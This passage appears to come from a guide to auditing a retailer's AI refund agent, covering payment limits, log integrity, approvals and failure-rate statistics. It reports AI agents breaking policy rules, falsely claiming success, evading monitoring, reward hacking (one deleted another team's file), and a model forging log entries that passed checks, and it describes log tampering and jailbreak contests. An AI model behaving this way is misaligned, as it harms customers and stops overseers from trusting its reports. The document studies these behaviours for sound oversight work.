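California requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer can put all of this in its system card, so the officer may already have it.

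The release date helps match the model version, and the intended uses may show whether the laboratory meant the model for customer service. The risk summaries are much less relevant. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and mistaken refunds will not come close to that. The laws also do not cover the vendor, because it does not develop frontier models.

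California lets developers redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Illinois, which has passed a third such law, will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028.

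For the refund agent, the most useful information that might be redacted is probably how the laboratory's filters work and which attacks get past them, since those details would also help attackers. Redaction matters more for claims about the model's inner goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and includes a section on the scope of its redactions. Outside readers have to take any redacted part of that argument on trust.

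### When the vendor changes the model without saying so

Suppose the refund agent had started the March pilot on Fable 5.1, and the vendor moved it to Fable 5.2 on 12 March. The vendor might regard the change as routine maintenance, because Anthropic sells the newer model at a lower price and advertises up to 30% faster output.

The first claim to fail is that the deployed agent is the documented one. It is false from 12 March onwards if the run records show the new identifier, and the officer can't settle it if no record gives the version. The process claim about tests for hidden objectives now concerns a model that the retailer no longer uses. Anthropic may well have run similar tests on the new model, but the officer has to read its card to find out.

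Rate claims are harder to repair, because a sample of March replies now mixes two agents. Suppose 99.5% of replies followed the service guide before the change and 97.5% did afterwards. With equal traffic each day, the figure for the whole month is about 98.2%. That passes the 98% threshold in the rewritten claim, although the new agent would fail it. The officer should split the sample at the date of the change and judge the new agent only on replies sent after it.

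The $200 limit still applies, because the payment system rejects larger requests whichever model sends them. The check on approvals still works because it uses the payment and approval logs. Claims that depend on the retailer's own systems can still hold when the vendor changes the model without saying so.

The officer is most likely to notice a change of model if the record of every conversation includes an exact model identifier, which the vendor can pass on from the laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a system card for an October update to two models that kept their names, so a log entry that gave only "GPT-6 Sol" would look the same before and after the update. The officer can also check the laboratory's retirement notices without relying on the vendor. If the refund agent still works after the laboratory has switched off the documented version, the agent is running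 on a different one.

The officer can also send the agent the same set of test messages every week and watch for shifts in wording, speed or refusals. This can reveal a change but not its cause. paddo recounts that when Fable 5 returned from an export ban in July 2026, users were convinced that the model had got worse. Within a day, an outside benchmarking group showed that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Steady answers don't prove that nothing has changed, because a new model may handle the test messages as the old one did but differ on others.

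A contract can require the vendor to announce model changes, but the officer would still need the identifiers to check whether the vendor had done so.

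## Checking permissions, human approvals and logs

The strongest claims an outsider can verify are about limits set outside the model, such as the payment system's $200 limit on refunds. The officer only has to find out what the payment system will block, not predict what the model will do.

The $200 limit is much weaker if it exists only in the agent's instructions, because the model has to follow them and a customer may persuade it not to. "It never refunds more than $200" could describe either arrangement, so the officer first has to find out where the limit is set.

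### Testing the $200 limit

An engineer on the payment team can show the officer the rule itself, which may differ from its description. For example, *Understanding Cedar policies*, in the documentation for Amazon's cloud services (AWS), describes a tool with refunds limited to "$500 or less". The rule printed below that description permits only amounts under 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. This error is on the cautious side, but one in the other direction would cost money. AWS says its software can also turn a rule written in ordinary English into code, and somebody should read that code.

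The officer should also ask what happens to a request that no rule mentions. Amazon's system denies such a request by default, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it, as AWS explains. A system that allows such requests by default would let through a type of refund that nobody had thought of.

The engineer then uses the agent's credentials to send a forbidden request straight to the payment system. Asking the agent for $201 in the chat window would not test the payment system's limit, because the model may decline even if no such limit exists. AWS offers a sample test that requests $750 and expects a refusal, but that would not show whether the limit was $500 or $700. Testing close to the $200 limit is more informative. A $200 refund should go through and a $200.01 refund should not. The officer can also try a $250 refund with an approval that belongs to another order,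 and a refund of 200 pounds, which is worth more than $200. After each attempt, the officer checks the payment log, because an error message does not prove that no money moved.

Finally, the officer checks whether the agent can move money without going through the gateway, the software between the agent and its tools. AWS describes its enforcement as applying to tool traffic that passes through its gateway. The agent might bypass the gateway with an old key to the payment system, for example, or a tool that edits the price of an order. The payment team can list every account and key that can issue refunds, and the officer can ask which of them the agent or the vendor's software holds. The officer can also compare a month of payment records with the gateway's log. Any refund missing from the log either bypassed the gateway or wasn't logged. There is less to check if the limit is inside the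 payment system, because card refunds have to go through that system whatever software requests them, although store credit may not.

An audit can easily leave out any attempt at a forbidden action. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) instruct auditors to confirm that a firm using AI does not rely solely on its providers' audits. But the guidelines' five checks on agents' security boundaries cover the firm's policy on agents, staff training, approval of tools, monitoring and the vendor's documentation. An auditor could complete all five without trying a forbidden action, although the guidelines include abuse tests under other headings.

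### When a limit is exact

A successful test shows that the system refused one request. To conclude that it will refuse every such request, the officer also needs to know the rule and how requests are routed. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) gives two conditions under which a gate, meaning software that can refuse the agent's requests, makes a prohibition exact, so that it holds in every run of that deployment, including untested ones. Every relevant request must pass through the gate, and the information the gate checks must still be current when the action happens.

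The amount of a single refund easily meets the second condition, because the request contains it. A limit of $200 per order is harder to enforce, because the gate has to look up what the agent has already refunded. If two $200 requests for the same order arrive together and the gate checks both before paying either, both pass and the customer gets $400. The engineer can test for this by sending two requests at once.

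Huang's evidence comes from 456 recorded runs of a telecom customer service agent. The policy barred the agent from restoring a phone line after reading that the line's contract had ended. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes because it checked only the outcome, not the steps. When Huang replayed the recordings through a gate, the gate rejected all 30 requests, so a deployment can enforce a rule even if its model breaks that rule almost every time.

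The guarantee covers only the deployment with the gate, and only what the records contain. A gate can refuse to restore a line whose record shows an ended contract, but it will give the wrong result if the record is wrong. Likewise, a gate that enforces the retailer's return deadline can wrongly accept or reject a return if the delivery date in the order database is wrong.

Gates also can't ensure that the agent takes the actions it should. The payment system can block a forbidden refund, but it can't make the agent pay every customer who qualifies or mention the exception for sale items. Huang's replay also could not show what the agent would have done after a refusal. An agent blocked from sending $300 might try two payments of $150, which is another reason to limit the total refunded per order.

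### One email claim in five states of evidence

The limit establishes what the agent can do. The claim that staff approved March's large refunds is an event claim, so verifying it requires records of what happened. Zhao examines a similar claim by an invented firm whose agent reads, summarises and emails the documents for one legal matter. The firm states that "a person approves every external email".

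Zhao first narrows the statement to the claim that every email with an attachment sent to an outside address in March met version 3 of the firm's policy. The policy requires each of these emails to fall within a grant, a permission from the firm's authorization server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out, and one grant may cover several documents for the same recipient.

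Three systems keep records relevant to the claim. The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs the permissions it grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries.

In the first state, the auditor has only the agent's settings. They include an approval step and let the agent email any address, although its work involves just one outside lawyer. The auditor can check how the agent is configured but cannot tell whether the March claim is true, because settings do not record emails.

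The auditor then obtains all three logs for one email. The authorization server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged delivery a second later. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three logs. This email met the policy, but the March claim isn't supported until the auditor has matched every other delivery in the same way.

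The third state involves an email to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, under a user's account, but records no grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the server's complete log for the relevant period has no grant that covers it, which contradicts the March claim. Zhao cites a draft internet standard on agent identity, under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The user may well have meant to send the email. The verdict is only that the approval required by the policy did not exist.

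For another email, the agent's log contains no grant and no identifier linking it to other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The verdict on this email is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake, because a grant may have existed and been lost with the server's log.

In the last state, the agent's log carries valid signatures and lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a path it does not log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The server has no grant for the fourth email. The verdict on this email is undecidable too, because the policy covers only what the agent sent and nobody can tell who sent this one. The gateway could resolve such cases in future by recording which program sent each email.

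Given the fourth email, the retailer could take the simple precaution of giving the refund agent an account in the payment system that no member of staff can use.

### Why the agent's own log is not enough

Suppose the refund agent's log for March lists two refunds above $200, both approved. Those may have been the only two, or the agent may also have paid out a $400 refund that nobody approved and that is missing from the log. The log would be the same in either case, so someone who reads only the log can't tell whether every refund above $200 was approved. The verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the agent paid the $400 and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't.

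The same argument applies to a log of any length, because the log could always omit one more refund. Zhao concludes that records written only by the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, can never support a claim that every action complied. This holds even if nobody is hiding refunds, because a refund could still have happened without being logged.

However, a single exception can refute the claim. If the payment system shows that the agent paid a $400 refund, and the approval tool's complete log contains no approval for it, the claim is false whatever else happened. The approval log must be complete for the period in which somebody could have approved the refund, which is why the lost server log in the email case prevented a verdict.

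Zhao's proofs assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent writers accurately record what passes through them. The first assumption is debatable, because software can also write false entries. In the email case, the evidence that the agent had sent the press email included the agent's own entry. If the log might contain invented entries, the auditor would want the gateway to identify the sender.

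Zhao uses this argument to derive three conditions for supporting a claim about every action. The first is coverage, which requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. One source of such evidence is an independent record that neither the agent nor the team running it writes or can alter. For refunds, this is the payment log. The officer should compare it with the agent's log in both directions, to find refunds that the agent's log omits and refunds it lists that may never have happened. Auditors do much the same when they trace confirmations from banks and customers into a company's books.

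Whether the payment log counts as independent depends on who is checking it. The officer may accept it because the retailer's payment team is separate from the customer service team that runs the agent. An insurer may treat the whole retailer as the audited party and prefer the bank's record of refunds paid.

The second condition is that the approval must be tied to the details of the action. An entry that reads "refund approved" would look the same whether a person approved the $2,500 that was paid or only $250. The approval tool should therefore record the order, the amount, the approver and the time, and the payment system should check the order and amount against the request before paying. A log built to a standard may lack these fields. Zhao notes that the minimum audit fields in the draft standard on agent identity include the action requested, but not details such as its recipient.

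The third condition is that the checker tests completeness separately from integrity. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the agent's software wrote them. Vendors usually mean this when they call a log "tamper-proof".

### What hash chains and signatures miss

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes the amount in an entry, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Anyone who checks the chain will notice the mismatch.

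But a person who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash. To detect this, an outside party has to hold a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash from a known date, because a rewritten chain will not match it. A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, shows that the key holder vouched for an entry and that the entry has not changed since. But a vendor that holds the key can change an entry and sign the new version.

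None of these methods can reveal a refund that the log never included. Because the missing entry was never chained or signed, the hashes still match, the signatures are still valid, and the log still matches the outside party's checkpoint.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with aider, a coding agent. The researchers added a hash chain to the log that aider's harness keeps, then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model hadn't produced. All 28 records still passed the hash chain check. The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness, which recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Comparing this ledger with the log revealed all 28 errors.

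That was an easy test, because the researchers knew what was false. In a harder test, they fixed their rules for comparing records before any runs and used a model from another company. The comparison found 64 of 66 altered records, and its check for invented entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. When the researchers gave an AI model the rules and asked it to write false entries that would pass, it succeeded 35 times by reusing genuine sentences from the record. After a small repair, all 50 attempts in the next round failed.

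Logs can also lose entries even when nobody interferes with them. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool request at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks again, but records neither step. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent unmodified and found tool requests missing from the logs in 19 of 28 runs. Each log looked complete, so they found the gaps only by comparing the logs with their ledger.

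Reading the logs more carefully is a poor substitute for a second record. The researchers made one change to each of 115 logs and asked AI models whether anyone had tampered with them. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals, which would leave an officer investigating many unaltered logs.

The experiments used short coding tasks, so the percentages may not apply to customer service, but agents there probably lack a second record too. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself. Three had a log that could only be added to, but the framework wrote it. The other thirteen had no such log.

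The retailer is in a better position because its payment system already keeps a separate record of refunds. It needs copies of replies from the message system that delivers them, since the vendor's conversation log has the same weakness as aider's. It may also need logs that only the vendor or the laboratory holds, and it should secure access to them before signing the contract.

A second record should be as close as possible to the action. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues altered the result of a failed software test so that both the model and the log received a pass. The ledger of messages also showed a pass, because that was what the model had been told. The ledger of programs showed the failure in all 11 runs where there was one to hide, because it held the failure code that the test program had returned. Similarly, the refund agent's message "I have refunded you $80" is only evidence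 of what the agent wrote, so a compliance officer should check the payment log to see what the customer received.

### What an approval record shows about oversight

With the payment log and a detailed approval log, the officer can verify that a signed-in member of staff approved each large refund in March. The retailer values approval because it expects a person to catch mistakes, but the logs do not show whether the person looked at the refund. According to Zhao, no approval record can establish what the approver understood.

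One concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out a problem, these participants were more likely to miss it than people working without the aid. Some also followed the aid's advice when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

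In a more recent study of a related problem, Dai and colleagues tested how well people notice errors in an agent's account of its own work. Twenty volunteers judged the same 115 altered logs and their originals, with three people reading each log. By majority vote, they identified 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. They knew that logs might be altered, because the researchers asked them about it. Staff with a queue of refunds have less reason to be suspicious, although a refund request is much shorter than a coding log.

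If 1% of the refund agent's 40,000 monthly conversations lead to a refund above $200, staff have 400 approvals to make each month. Zhao warns that approving every action one at a time may invite automation bias. A person could instead approve a defined batch. After a product recall, for example, a manager could approve one list of 60 orders with the amount for each. Zhao offers no evidence that people examine batches more carefully, but the officer could still match every payment to the list.

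The officer can also collect some evidence of whether staff read the requests they approve. If staff approve most requests within two seconds, they are not opening the order. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may be sending good requests. A better test is to add some requests that break the policy, with the payment step disabled, and count how many of them staff reject. If staff approve 8 of 20, the approval step is a weak safeguard, even though the log names an approver for every refund. Staff will catch more bad requests if the approval screen takes the order details from the database instead of the agent's summary, because an agent that has made a mistake is likely to write a summary that supports it.

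### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing these systems be able to understand their limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. A log of approvals does not show that a firm meets the first two of these requirements, because it records only that someone approved an action, not whether they looked at it first.

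Neither article applies yet, because a 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I. An agent that refunds shoppers does not obviously belong in either group, though its vendor may still mention Article 12 in a brochure.

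One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A firm that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. As of October 2026, only one such standard for AI systems had appeared, on quality management.

Two standards on logging are in preparation. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the international technical foundation and the European prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act. Zhao found that in September 2026 ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 was still under approval. A draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A vendor that claims today to comply with any of the three is referring to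 a draft, and the officer should ask which version.

CEN, the European standards committee, sent out its draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, for comment in May 2026. The draft defines integrity as accuracy and completeness together, while Zhao treats completeness separately. A vendor whose log has an unbroken hash chain but leaves out some refunds could therefore claim integrity in Zhao's sense but not in the European one.

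CEN also defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's operation from its automatic logs for an authority or the provider to verify that it worked as intended. Because the AI system generates these logs itself, meeting the definition would not necessarily give the retailer an independent record.

The draft defines harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, and counts property damage only when it can lead to one of these. A month of mistaken refunds, the kind of loss that worries the retailer, would rarely qualify. Even after the standards are final, the retailer will have to decide for itself which refund records to keep and who should write them.

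## Judging test results and failure rates

A payment limit that blocks a $300 refund won't stop the agent from giving a customer the wrong return deadline. For mistakes like that, the vendor claims a failure rate, such as fewer than 1% of replies being wrong. To check the claim, someone has to run test conversations, or sample real ones, and count the failures. An agent that fails in 1% of conversations would get through 100 tests without a failure more than a third of the time, so 100 tests with no failures don't establish a failure rate of zero, though the vendor may present them that way.

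### What a clean test shows

Let p be the agent's true failure rate and n the number of test runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. The vendor's 100 clean conversations therefore give a bound of about 3%.

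| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Monthly failures the bound allows in 40,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 40 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4 |

The last column gives an upper bound, and the agent may do much better. But a retailer that can't tolerate 400 wrong answers a month needs more than 299 clean runs. Lowering the bound to one failure a month would require about 120,000 clean runs, equal to three months of the agent's entire traffic.

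The 95% confidence level describes how often the method works, not the chance that this particular agent fails less than 1% of the time. Out of 100 agents that each fail exactly 1% of the time, about five would pass a 299-run test with no failures. A vendor that runs this test ten times on such an agent has a 40% chance of getting at least one pass to advertise, so the officer should ask how many tests the vendor ran.

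A test with failures can still establish the claim, but it needs more runs. For a 1% bound, the vendor needs 473 runs if one fails and 628 if two fail, and it has to choose the number of runs before it starts. An observed rate below 1% is not always enough. Two wrong replies in 500 is a rate of 0.4%, but the upper bound is about 1.3%, so this sample does not establish "fewer than 1%".

Reading the conversations may cost more than running them. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each, 299 conversations take about ten hours and 29,956 take about a thousand hours. Software can check every refund against the policy's amounts and deadlines, so the retailer can test enough conversations to establish a very low upper bound on the rate of forbidden refunds. It probably can't do the same for misleading advice, because people would have to read those conversations.

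### Graders that miss failures

The calculation assumes that the grader, whether a person or an AI judge, catches every failure. If the grader catches only 70% of them, an agent with a failure rate of p appears to fail at a rate of 0.7p. The 299 clean runs put a 1% upper bound on 0.7p, so the bound on p is 1% / 0.7, or about 1.4%. For the refund agent, this allows up to 571 failures a month instead of 400. The vendor would need 427 clean runs to bring the bound back to 1%.

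Extra runs help only if the grader can detect each kind of failure at least some of the time. If it always overlooks the missing exception for sale items, more runs won't reveal that failure. Im's main AI judge had this kind of gap, passing at least 10 of 11 conversations that contained a forbidden change. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but if a judge caught only one in eleven such failures, a 1% upper bound on their rate would rise to 11%.

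Long runs are especially hard to grade. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a test of whether AI models can find the commands a research agent used to cheat. The test contains 169 human-audited runs, which average 264 commands, typically with only one cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cheats and false alarms. All but one of the other models scored below 53. Refund conversations are much shorter, so graders should do better on them.

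How much cheating an audit finds also depends on how thorough the audit is. Earlier audits of a cybersecurity benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. But Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited each run of 22 models individually and found cheating in 37.1% of passes.

An officer can measure a grader's catch rate by testing it on known mistakes. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) treats human inspection and AI judges as potentially unreliable, so the benchmark includes planted opportunities to cheat, and software can detect when an agent takes them. The retailer could similarly mix 50 conversations containing known mistakes into the sample. If the grader flags 35 of them, its catch rate is about 70%, though with only 50 cases this estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points.

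Graders also raise false alarms, which make an agent look worse than it is. A vendor has good reason to reread the flagged conversations and clear the false alarms, but much less reason to reread the conversations that passed, so the officer should ask for a second look at a sample of those.

### Repeated and near-identical tests

Runs are often not independent. In Huang's example, the telecom agent attempted each of 114 tasks four times, for 456 recorded runs, and never broke a rule allowing at most one tool call per message. Treating all 456 runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.66% on the rate of violations, while counting only the 114 tasks gives 2.6%. The lower figure is too optimistic because an agent that handles a task correctly once will probably do so again.

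A vendor's test set can be far more repetitive than this. It might contain 3,000 messages made from 50 templates, with only the customer's name and order number changed. If the agent handles all 3,000 without a failure, the results seem to give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But if it treats every message from a template alike, the vendor has effectively run only 50 tests, and the bound is 5.8%.

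The right figure usually lies somewhere between the two. A test with no failures can't show where, because it gives no evidence of whether failures cluster. Without other evidence, the officer should count the templates.

### Customers who differ from the test cases

A failure rate also depends on what customers ask. Suppose the agent gets 4% of conversations about sale items wrong and 0.2% of all others. If one test conversation in ten is about a sale item, the overall rate is 0.58%, which satisfies the vendor's claim. During a clearance, when four in ten real conversations are about sale items, the rate rises to 1.72%. The agent hasn't changed, but it makes 688 mistakes that month instead of 232.

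With results for each type of request, the retailer can recalculate the overall failure rate for its own mix of customers. The results also show how little some types were tested. If the test included only ten conversations about sale items and none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate for that type is 26%, even if the full test had 3,000 runs.

The most relevant sample comes from real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained severe cases of an agent misrepresenting its success, and a similar share contained severe cases of evading monitoring. These percentages don't apply to refunds, but the retailer can sample its March pilot the same way. Using real conversations also reduces the risk, covered in the next section, that the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Customers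 in December may still ask different questions from those in March.

### Attackers who adapt

The vendor's other rate claim is that the agent resists 99% of attacks. That rate, measured against the vendor's own list of attacks, puts no bound on how often future attacks will succeed, because attackers look for messages that work. A customer who finds a message that produces a forbidden refund can send it again and post it online for others to use. Nearly every attempt may then succeed until somebody repairs the agent. The officer also can't use the rate as a failure rate for ordinary customers. Huang allows evidence from an attack suite to count only for attacks like those in the suite, unless a separate argument supports extending it.

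Even a fixed failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes contests in which people compete for prizes by breaking models' safeguards. In the November 2026 contest, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. The success rate was 0.3% for the most resistant model and 11.4% for the least resistant. At 0.3%, a person who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so they may need fewer.

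A report should give the number of tries behind each figure. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, writes that hidden instructions defeated Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in "94.3% of 15 attempts". Since 94.3% of 15 is not a whole number, this probably means that 94.3% of attacks worked at least once in 15 tries. If the tries were independent, the success rate would be about 17% per try, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either number.

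Whatever the resistance rate, the payment system's $200 limit still caps each refund.

### Four checks on the same 456 runs

A test can also miss failures that its grader doesn't check for. Huang showed this by adding checks one at a time to the telecom agent's recorded runs. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and talked to simulated customers.

| Check added | What it looks for | Runs flagged so far |
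|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scoring | A wrong final outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | A breach of any of 19 rules from the company's policy and procedures | 391 |
| Support check | A sale or a claim of success that the agent's own readings don't support | 401 |
| Warning monitor | Early patterns typical of runs that fail | 407 |

The benchmark's scoring missed 160 runs in which the agent broke a rule on the way to an acceptable outcome. In one run that the support check flagged, the agent read that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer that plenty was left, and then sold a $2 top-up anyway. This broke no rule, because the agent had checked the usage and the price as the policy required. The agent also ended many runs by announcing that it had fixed the fault, but in 123 of 181 such announcements, it had not run a successful diagnostic since its last change.

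The monitor is less independent of the benchmark than it appears, because Huang trained it on the benchmark's verdicts. It flagged 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark failed, but none of the 30 runs, mentioned earlier, in which the agent restored a line despite an ended contract. If a vendor cites both a benchmark and a monitor trained on that benchmark, the two count as one source of evidence. The six runs that only the monitor flagged may not have been failures, since Huang set it to accept false alarms in up to 10% of good runs.

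No check flagged the other 49 runs, but this does not prove that the agent complied in them. Each of the four checks detects only one kind of failure, so they would miss any other kind. The 407 flagged runs, out of 456, did not necessarily harm customers, because some of the rules are procedural, such as looking at the phone's status bar before attempting a repair.

Changing the denominator can change a result as much as changing the check. The rule about ended contracts applied in only 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30 of them by restoring the line. That is a 94% failure rate when the rule applied, but only 6.6% of all runs, which may sound tolerable for an old model. The retailer should ask for both rates for each rule in its refund policy.

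### A ledger of what the tests establish

Huang records the results in a ledger, with an entry for each obligation, meaning a requirement on a particular deployment. The entry specifies when the obligation applies and what evidence would be enough. That evidence may be an exact guarantee for every run, no breaches on a named set of tests, or a bound on the failure rate in a stated kind of use. For a named test set, the obligation must also have come up during the tests, since an agent can't break a rule about sale items if nobody asks about one.

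An obligation is established if the evidence meets that standard. It is addressed but not established if a check exists but its results fall short, and unaddressed if no available check could settle it. For the telecom agent, the tests established compliance with seven of the twenty rules on the 456 runs, and the agent broke each of the other thirteen at least once. Huang left the overall risk of breaking the policy in real use unaddressed because no method in the study could put an upper bound on it.

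A ledger for the refund agent might begin like this:

| Obligation | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $200 without approval | The payment system's rule, with evidence that every refund passes through it | Established for this deployment |
| No forbidden refund in the vendor's test set | 299 clean runs that exercised every refund rule | Established for the test set only |
| Fewer than 1% of replies misleading in ordinary use | Two misleading replies in a random sample of 500 from March | Addressed, not established |
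| No disclosure of one customer's address to another | None | Unaddressed |

The ledger stops the officer from using evidence for one row to fill another. The second row can't support the third, because the vendor's test set is not ordinary use. The same applies to outcomes and rules. Huang shows that

P(rule broken) ≤ P(bad outcome) + P(rule broken, good outcome)

A vendor that has tested only outcomes has an upper limit on the rate of bad outcomes but none on the rate of rule-breaking. Even if bad outcomes occur in at most 1% of runs, the agent could break rules in nearly every run.

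Adding up separate bounds also weakens the guarantee. If ten obligations each have a 1% bound at 95% confidence, Huang's method guarantees only that, with 50% confidence, the chance of breaking at least one is at most 10%. The officer can avoid this by sampling conversations once, checking each against all ten obligations, and counting a conversation as a failure if it breaches any of them.

Like the rewritten claims, the ledger leaves out any harm that nobody thought of, so the file may look more complete than it is.

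### One score for several sources

Test reports often combine very different cases in a single number. One example is the overall score of 0.654, mentioned earlier, for the rules that spot unnecessary permissions. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this score on a benchmark built from 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. The table compares the rules with the trivial method of flagging every permission as unnecessary.

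| Source | Flag everything | The rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | 0.154 | 0.411 | +0.257 |
| injecagent | 0.750 | 0.961 | +0.211 |
| synthetic | 0.763 | 0.842 | +0.079 |
| crewai | 0.388 | 0.448 | +0.060 |
| sweagent | 0.574 | 0.570 | −0.004 |
| mcp | 0.654 | 0.644 | −0.010 |
| All six | 0.601 | 0.654 | +0.053 |

The scores are F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of flags that are correct, and R is recall, the share of real problems that the method flags. Flagging everything catches every problem, so R is 1 and the score depends only on how common the problems are. An overall score of 0.601 for flagging everything means about 43% of the permissions were unnecessary.

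The rules score lowest on n8n, at 0.411, but this is also their largest improvement over the baseline of flagging everything. Unnecessary permissions are rare on n8n, so flagging everything scores only 0.154 there. On two other sources, the rules do slightly worse than flagging everything.

The highest score, 0.961 on the injecagent configurations, may reflect how the researchers assembled the data rather than skill at judging permissions. The permission that the task needs always comes first in these configurations, and Zhao and colleagues found that a rule that looks only at the order scores a perfect 1. The labels also differ in quality. For sweagent, a permission counted as unnecessary if the agent had not used it in one recorded run, although the agent might need it in the next.

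The retailer can apply the same check to its own vendor. If 97% of the customers in a test qualify for a refund, an agent that pays everyone is right 97% of the time. An agent advertised as 98% accurate on that test is one percentage point better. The officer should ask how often the agent refused refunds to the 3% who did not qualify.

### Reading a public ranking

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026, and one of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat. Cheating, or reward hacking, means satisfying a task's checks without achieving the task's purpose. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

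GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 (the model inside the refund agent) and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. The rates were highest for Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%.

Differences that large are useful to a buyer. The uncertainty interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, far below 50%. If a vendor's agent ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the officer would have good reason to ask what keeps it from cheating or to prefer a rival. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which gives the test some protection against gaming. The company pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

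The ranking is much less useful for choosing between the leading models. With only 25 scenarios, a single scenario can account for most of a low score. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. An average of 4.1% could come from a model that cheated in every run of one scenario and almost never elsewhere. If that scenario resembled refund work, the average would badly understate the risk, so the officer should look at the results for each scenario, which Gray Swan publishes.

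Models also rank differently on different tests. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions, which may matter more for an agent that reads customers' messages. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models cheated in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

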